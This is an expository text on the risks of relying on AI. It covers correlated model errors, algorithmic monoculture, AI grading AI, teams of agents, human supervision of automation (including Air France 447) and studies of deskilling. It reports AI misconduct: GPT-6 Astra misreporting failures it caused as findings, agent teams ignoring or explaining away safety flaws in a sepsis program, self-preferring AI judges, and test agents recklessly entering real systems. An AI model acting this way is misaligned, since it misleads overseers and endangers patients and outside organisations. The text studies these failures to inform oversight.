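φ shows whether two models fail on the same questions, but on a multiple-choice question they could still fail in different ways, and the disagreement would warn the user. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, against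 13% for random choices.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to nearly all the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and two people who had never met would tend to pick those too. Faulty questions may also explain part of the agreement among the best models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

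*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made in forecasting real events. Each model gave probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, even though competing companies built them. By the formula above, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to roughly two independent forecasters.

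The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. If three sensible forecasters separately give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three have the same large error. Some of the correlation therefore comes from bad luck that would have affected any good forecaster.

Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus crowd's forecast before the launch with its forecast from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasters do when news comes in. After allowing for this, he found that the crowd had moved only about 2% of the way towards the models, with a margin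 of error from −3% to 7%.

This is weak evidence that the errors have not spread. A study of this size would miss a real effect as small as 2% about three times in four. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and as a crowd they were much more accurate than any of the three models. In February 2023, ChatGPT was two months old and none of the three models had been released, so the forecasters could have picked up only errors that these models shared with earlier ones.

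Even before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors across five subjects followed a pattern similar to the models' (a correlation of 0.87). For example, both greatly overestimated how likely events in technology were. Spiro infers that the models learned these biases from what people had written, not the other way around, though five subjects are too few to settle the matter. If he is right, a model may confirm a person's mistaken hunch even if that person has never used one before.

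### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Separate firms that rely on the same tool can also share its errors, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still get worse results than if they had all relied on their own judgement.

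Suppose two firms are each hiring one person from the same three applicants, only one of whom is good. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available. A firm's own interviewer ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, and an algorithm that both firms can use does so 70% of the time. Otherwise the good applicant is equally likely to come second or third, and the order of the other two is random.

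If both firms use the algorithm, the first to choose gets the good applicant 70% of the time. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the second firm chooses from the same list and gets the good applicant only if he was ranked second, which happens in 15% of all cases. One of the firms therefore hires him 85% of the time.

If both firms use their own interviewers, the first firm hires him 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second firm's fresh list puts him above the other remaining applicant 70% of the time. That adds 28 percentage points, so one of the two firms hires him 88% of the time. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring him, averaged over the two possible orders.

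| | Other firm uses its interviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its interviewer | 44% | 40.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm is more likely to hire the good applicant if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring that applicant, compared with 44% when neither does. The good applicant is most likely to be hired, at 91%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its interviewer, but the second firm could then improve its own chance by switching to the algorithm.

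Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers two firms and several common ways of modelling errors in rankings. However accurate the firms' own interviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that will produce this result, but its advantage has to be small. In the example, if the algorithm put the good applicant first more than 76% of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it than by both using their interviewers.

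The losses in their examples are also small. In one, firms that share the algorithm do about 4% worse than firms that use their own evaluators. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos later put a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). If every source is more likely to rank a pair of applicants correctly than wrongly, the best arrangement is at most twice as good as the one self-interested firms settle on. The limit weakens if the sources are systematically biased against some applicants.

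A small average loss can still fall heavily on a few people. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs, letting each firm interview the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random from 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). But all the firms were filling the same job, so good judges would also have turned down many of the same people, and the 20% includes unsuitable applicants as well as those the models misjudged.

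A firm can escape some shared errors by retraining its model, depending on where the errors came from. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors due to random choices during training from errors due to the data. Retraining on the same data can remove the first kind, because a new run makes different random choices. It cannot help an applicant from a group that the data leave out. If one person in a thousand belongs to that group, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Every model trained on a sample that omits the group may reject the same qualified person.

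### Systems that check each other

Companies increasingly use one model to mark another's work. A model that marks answers by comparing them with its own will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake, and reject a right one if its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that models judging this way overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Some gave especially generous scores to models from their own company.

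Models also tend to favour their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. An employee who asks a model to choose between its draft and her improved version may lose the improvements. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more so.

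A model can also miss a flaw in its own work by misdiagnosing what went wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

Dividing the work among several agents creates another problem, because each may leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager split a programming job among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000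 per patient on average. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams of agents chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the job was to build a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who had tested only single agents could not have predicted either result.

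The researchers had coders review each other's work in some teams, had the manager review it in others, and gave each coder a separate reviewer in others. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams less often tested the finished sepsis program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. Those that did were less likely to try to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's concern. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers allowed for differences in testing,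 discovering and fixing. On the news recommender, these differences explained much less of the gap.

The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. With both measures, the sepsis teams were about as safe as single agents.

The study used only Claude models and took a single agent's choice as the standard for a good balance between safety and cost. Its evidence about responsibility also came from a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the transcripts and recorded which agents had tested the program or passed over a problem. The researchers gave it each run's outcome beforehand, which may have influenced what it looked for, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

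## What is lost when a person supervises instead of doing the task

If neither a reviewer nor a second system catches an error, an organisation may still rely on a supervisor to notice the problem and take over. People supervised chemical plants and power stations in this way decades before anyone supervised an AI agent. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the work and takes away the practice and knowledge they need to do it.

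### The work left over

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argues that a designer who sees operators as unreliable may try to replace them, but can automate only the tasks she can specify. The operators keep the rest, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

An operator who takes over from an automatic controller needs skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge reasons that an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like the beginner. He will also find it hard to tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. He usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than he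 would on an ordinary day.

Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process works mainly by trying things and seeing what happens. Many supervisors in 1983 had run their plants by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated systems depended on those skills, which later generations of operators would not have.

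Even a well-practised operator has to know what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They formed expectations about what would happen next and what they would have to do. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm has to act before she has formed those expectations.

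Watching for trouble is hard too. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Designers add alarms, but someone has to notice if an alarm has failed. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a heating system with a leak may hold the temperature steady by gradually opening a valve until it is fully open.

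Finally, a company installs the machine because it makes certain decisions faster or better than the operator. She can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to tell which ones to accept. Bainbridge calls this kind of checking "an impossible task". That is too strong for results that are easier to check than to produce, such as a completed sudoku, but it fits many decisions about a process that is still running.

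Automation can still reduce accidents even when operators lose skill. Suppose operators handle 50 disturbances a year by hand and lose control of 1% of them, which causes an accident every two years on average. A new controller then deals safely with 49 of the 50, and the operators, now out of practice, lose control of the remaining one 20% of the time. Accidents fall by 60%, to one every five years, while the number of disturbances the operators face falls by 98%. If they lost control more than half the time, the plant would be more dangerous than it was without the controller. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which need people least often, may need the greatest investment in training them.

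### Why supervisors stop looking

The students in Skitka's flight simulation overlooked many of their aid's failures on flights of only about eight minutes, so long, dull shifts cannot be the whole explanation for poor monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once, so that manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Skitka's students had to track a target by hand, and their performance suffered as soon as they looked away from it, whereas they could usually ignore the gauges without consequence.

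An ambulance dispatcher might be in the same position. She answers emergency calls while software assigns the vehicles. Every call needs her attention, but the assignments have been right for months, so she checks them less and less. Skipping a check saves her a few seconds and does no harm until the software sends an ambulance to the wrong side of the river. Such errors are even harder to catch because they are rare, as in baggage screening.

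Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. One reason may be that in ordinary practice the machine almost always works, so people learn that they can safely look elsewhere. Complacency is also separate from loss of skill. The dispatcher may still be excellent at assigning ambulances by hand, and would correct the mistake at once if she saw it.

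### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight using recorders raised from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, in cloud and light turbulence. The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. When the computers detected that the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and then so did the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets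 the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display recovers |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
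| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft has stalled and is falling fast |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The copilot at the controls climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not by enough, and then raised it again. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. When the captain came back, they told him they had lost control and had tried everything. The captain did not identify the stall either.

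### How far the accident bears out Bainbridge

The lack of practice is the clearest match. The two copilots had 2,936 and 6,547 hours of flying experience, but airline pilots did not fly by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft has little margin before it stalls. They had trained for stalls in basic flying lessons and in one or two simulator sessions on another Airbus model, which simulated low altitude and in which they expected the warning. Both had practised losing their speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but that exercise followed a known script and showed none of the failure messages that filled the screen on the real flight. The BEA thinks this may explain why they did not connect the failure with the procedure for it.

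The copilot at the controls also behaved much like Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator. When the aircraft began to roll, he moved the stick almost from one limit to the other, which kept the aircraft rolling. Lack of practice was only part of the reason, because the backup mode had also changed how the aircraft responded to the stick. The BEA attributes his excessive first pull back on the stick to surprise and shock, made worse by the lack of training in high-altitude handling. It lists several possible reasons why he kept pulling up, including a wish to climb out of the cloud, but could not settle on one.

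The pilots had little time to work out the state of the aircraft. The automatic systems had been reducing thrust to slow the aircraft, and when they disconnected, the engines stayed at 84% of their rated speed, below the 95% needed for level flight. Eighteen seconds passed before the thrust increased, and by then the aircraft was already climbing steeply. The captain returned less than three minutes before the impact, too late to question the copilots, as he would have needed to do to understand what had happened.

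Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A warning did sound when the autopilot disconnected. The computers had also detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. They did display a maximum speed, which may have led the pilots to fear flying too fast.

The accident does not support the part of her argument about fading attention. The copilots realised immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, and they identified the speed problem within about ten seconds. But they may have relied too much on another automatic aid, the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's movements. The bars disappeared and later reappeared with instructions to raise the nose, which the BEA thinks the copilot probably followed. It also suggests that he may have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall, which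 was nearly true in the normal mode.

There is also stronger evidence that the pilots had never learned certain skills than that they had lost them. The copilot at the controls joined Air France's pilot training in 2003 and qualified on an automated Airbus the next year. He belonged to the later generation of operators that Bainbridge worried about. But a single accident has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the crew's chances would have improved with more manual flying.

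### Other causes

The investigators also found problems with the cockpit's design. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and may have made that warning harder to take in. The stall warning then stopped when the measured speeds fell so low that the computers treated them as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was correct, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the copilot responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. Neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his stick.

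The two copilots also stopped working as a team. The less experienced one was flying and was supposed to be standing in for the captain, but the other took the lead without either of them saying so. Neither clearly explained what he was trying to do.

Other crews had faced the same failure before. Almost all of those who heard the stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and in the cases the BEA studied, no crew had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed readings. Those flights still stayed close to their intended paths, so crews often managed to take over without following the official procedure.

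Their success helped to hide the danger. Air France, Airbus and the aviation authorities knew that ice could block the probes, and worked on replacing them. But they also treated the risk as under control because pilots had a procedure for it, and did not recognise that crews repeatedly failed to use it.

### From doing to checking in the office

Office workers who take over from an AI tool usually have more than four minutes. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure, so sudden takeover should be less of a problem at a desk than in a cockpit. Office workers still shift from doing the work to supervising it, however. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of how generative AI was used at work from 319 people who used it there at least once a week.

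Participants said they thought critically in 555 of the examples, or 59%. Many checked facts against other sources; for example, one nurse compared a leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Others edited the tone or kept only the parts that applied to them. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from doing tasks to "stewardship", in which the worker guides the tool, judges its output and remains accountable for the result.

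The survey also asked how much effort six kinds of thinking took compared with working without AI. For five of them, such as recalling facts and combining ideas, people reported less effort in 69% to 79% of examples and more effort in only 4% or 5%. The sixth, judging quality, took less effort in 55% of examples and more in 16%, so the tools saved the least effort on the work a supervisor has to do.

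People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. In Lee and colleagues' statistical model, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. If one person had a 60% chance of reporting it, a similar person who was one point more confident in the AI would have about a 43% chance. By contrast, each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds.

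Some participants had good reasons to check less, such as a task that did not matter much. Others wanted to check but lacked the knowledge, and 44 people mentioned a lack of time. A sales representative who risked being fired for missing a daily quota said they used AI to save time. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns left the checking to another part of the team. These workers resemble the dispatcher more than the pilots, since they had other work to attend to or had reason to think checking was someone else's job.

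Lee and colleagues suggest that people who think carefully only about high-stakes work may lose the practice they need for it. They did not test this. They surveyed people once, about tasks the participants chose, and did not measure participants' skills or the quality of their work. The survey also cannot show whether confidence in AI reduces critical thinking, because people may be confident in AI on the tasks that need little thought.

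The self-reports are hard to interpret because some participants confused using less effort overall with putting less effort into critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the answer. A lawyer who said that checking took less effort might have checked just as well with the tool's help, or might have checked less. Participants also couldn't report errors they had overlooked. About 72% of them were under 35. All were regular users, so the results leave out people who had tried AI and given it up.

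### Supervising an agent

An AI agent is more like an automated plant than a chatbot is, because it can take many actions before anyone looks at its work. Its supervisor can often pause it, which a pilot cannot do with an aircraft, but she will do so only if she knows something is wrong.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which the people in charge wrongly believed that the agents were working in a simulation with no internet access. The agents had been told the same. A faulty setup had connected them to the internet, and they entered real organisations' systems. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each. Anthropic identified three of the incidents by searching records afterwards, but did not find the fourth, from January, until August. It judged that the models had also acted recklessly, so the faulty setup was not the only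 cause.

Bainbridge's operator knows too little about the current state of the process and has to find out, whereas the people running these tests thought they already knew. A supervisor with such a false belief has no reason to investigate and may mistake a harmful action for part of a harmless exercise.

### Responsibility without control

When a supervised system causes harm, the supervisor is often the obvious person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which responsibility falls on a person who had limited control over what an automated system did. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones*, her 2019 article, discusses Flight 447 among other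 cases.

The flight shows how a person can have responsibility without control. The captain left without formally naming a replacement or answering the younger copilot's concerns about the weather ahead. According to the BEA, whose investigations do not assign blame, this copilot then had all the responsibilities of a relief captain but did not feel he had the information he needed. He made serious errors, but blaming him alone would leave the problems with the warning, the training and the neglected reports from earlier flights uncorrected.

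Some supervisors who get the blame did have real control over the outcome. A lawyer who files invented cases could easily have looked them up, whereas the clerk who has forty seconds to approve each reply to a complaint has much less control. Whether it is fair to blame either of them depends on whether a competent person with the same time, information and training could have noticed the error and prevented the harm. If not, the responsibility belongs mainly to whoever designed the job. Someone must still be responsible, because otherwise, as Weizenbaum warned, the people affected would have no one to challenge.

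The European Union's AI Act places some of this burden on the companies that build AI systems. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

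Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the dates in force.

Knowing about automation bias may not help much. In the airliner simulator, a reminder of how to confirm a fire did not stop pilots from shutting down a healthy engine. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could provide clear displays and a stop button without knowing whether anyone would use them in time. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.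 If the clerk's work fell under these rules, her employer would struggle to argue that forty seconds per decision was enough support.

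## How reliance becomes dependence

Reliance becomes dependence when losing the system would leave a person worse off than if she had never had it. An overseer can have all the competence Article 26 requires when she starts the job and much less three years later.

A payroll clerk who once worked out sick pay by hand may forget the rules after five years of letting software apply them, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A colleague who joined after the software arrived may never have learned the rules. Another clerk may know them but abandon the calculation after a minute because she is used to getting the answer in a second. When the software fails, none of these clerks produces the right figure, but they need different kinds of help. Someone who has forgotten a skill can usually relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it, and someone who gives up too early may only need a reason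 to keep going.

### The dependence loop

Any of these changes could lead people to delegate more, which would weaken their skills further. Suppose an insurance assessor gets 85% of claims right alone, and her system gets 90% right. When she reviews its answers, she corrects half of its errors and wrongly changes 2% of its right answers. Some years later she is so out of practice that she would get only 70% right alone, and she corrects only a fifth of the system's errors.

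| | At first | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 85% | 70% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy with the system | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| Gain from using the system | 8.2 points | 20.2 points |
| System errors she corrects, per 1,000 claims | 50 | 20 |

Her results have got worse, yet she has more reason to use the system, because working without it would now lower her accuracy by 20 points instead of 8. The system also seems more reliable to her, since she notices fewer of its errors. If she responds by assessing even fewer claims herself, her skill will fall again.

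The damage is limited as long as the system keeps working. If she stopped reviewing, she would get the system's own 90%, which is better than she ever managed alone. She is in trouble if the system is unavailable, or if it gets worse and she can't tell.

### Giving up sooner

The best evidence that delegation weakens unaided performance comes from short experiments. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 people in the United States. In each, about half the participants, chosen at random, could use GPT-5 in a sidebar until it was removed without warning for the last three problems. The control group did all the problems without AI. Everyone received a flat fee, faced no penalty for wrong answers and could skip any problem.

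The first experiment used fractions, starting with problems such as 5/6 − 1/3 and building up to three-step calculations. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer by typing "answer?". After twelve problems, the AI group lost access to the chatbot.

| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
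|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is weaker than it looks. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying the chatbot's answers. This rule and an attention check, which a few others failed, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone removed would have scored zero on the last three problems, including them would have made the two groups almost level, at about 55%.

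Liu and colleagues corrected this in the second experiment. They first gave everyone three easy fraction problems to do without AI, and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, and took it away at the same point as the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still unlikely to be due to chance, whereas the gap in skipping could have been due to chance.

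The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. Participants answered one question alone, then five with or without GPT-5, then three alone. The researchers counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text in that time. In this experiment, the AI group answered fewer questions correctly and skipped more.

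An adult is unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so these results probably do not show deskilling in the strict sense. Part of the gap in problems solved comes from people being less willing to try. In each experiment, though, the extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap, even if people would have got every skipped problem right. Much of the rest may come from practice, since the control group had just worked through the earlier problems by hand.

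In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had received any help. The people who chose each way of working therefore probably differed in other respects too, and those differences had not shown up on three easy fraction problems. This means the comparison can't establish that hints are harmless.

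Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up over months of use. The participants also had nothing to gain from persisting. Someone who skips a fraction problem in an online study might try much harder on her own tax return.

### Learning to program with AI

People learning a subject for the first time have more to lose than people who already understand fractions. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning to use Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. The study came from Anthropic, an AI company that sells coding assistants. More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio.

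They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, one of which had to print a message every second while other parts of it ran. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot, GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, debugging (finding and diagnosing errors) and the ideas behind Trio.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to the chatbot. Everyone in the AI group completed the second program, whereas four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

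The largest gap was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. This is worrying for oversight because someone who reviews AI-written code needs debugging skills more than the ability to type the code herself. However, Shen and Tamkin had not originally planned to compare question types. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it measured what people had learned in one session and may not predict what they would know after months of work with Trio.

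Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the chatbot.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
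| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The successful approaches all involved trying to understand the code, which people could do even when the AI wrote it. The two people with the highest scores pasted in the AI's code, much like those who delegated everything, but then asked questions about it.

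These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost. Anthropic also says in its summary of the study that the patterns do not establish what caused the differences in learning.

Other research finds that the way people use AI matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a website that does not prevent AI use, and linked their records to supervised contests that ban AI. The patterns fit the idea that people who use AI alongside practice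 go on to qualify for these contests, while those who use it in place of practice do not, even though both could produce the same work on the website.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use it did so anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked compliance with screen recordings.

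### Colonoscopy in Poland

It is harder to tell whether experienced professionals lose skills they have practised for decades. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors measure how well they do this by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

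Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The clinics then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the tool's introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

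Before the clinics had the tool, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used the tool, the rate was 25.3%, higher than without it but no better than before it was introduced.

The comparison cannot show what the rate would have been without the tool, because there was no group of similar doctors who worked through the same months without AI. If such a group's detection rate had fallen from 28% to 24%, for example, about four points of the six-point fall in Poland would have happened without the tool. After the tool was introduced, the clinics assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date, but all the doctors in that comparison had been exposed to it.

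However, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many of the study's examinations after the introduction as before it. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are much less common in people under 60, but more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas.

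Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in detection after adjusting for age and sex. They could not adjust for differences they had not recorded, including how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap. Doctors with twice as many patients might have looked less carefully even without a new tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that detection may also vary with the season.

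Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, including one from 39.7% to about 28%. A clinic with an unusually high rate in autumn will tend to have a more ordinary one in winter, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Even if the tool did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, especially for doctors who kept practising without the tool on alternate days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use left them less motivated and focused when it was off, which is closer to making less effort than to losing a skill. They also point to a smaller experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had such a tool. Doctors who got into that habit might keep it on days without AI.

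### Studies in Japan and Norway

A longer study in Japan did not find a decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, where half of the examination rooms had an AI tool. The study analysed 4,712 patients, matching those examined with the tool to similar patients examined without it. Doctors who started with a high detection rate got better over that period even when they worked without AI, while those who started with a low rate stayed about the same.

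The study covered a single centre. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes its results, notes that the team included developers of the tool. Like the Polish study, it also lacked a comparison with doctors who did not use AI. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, and this could hide a loss caused by AI.

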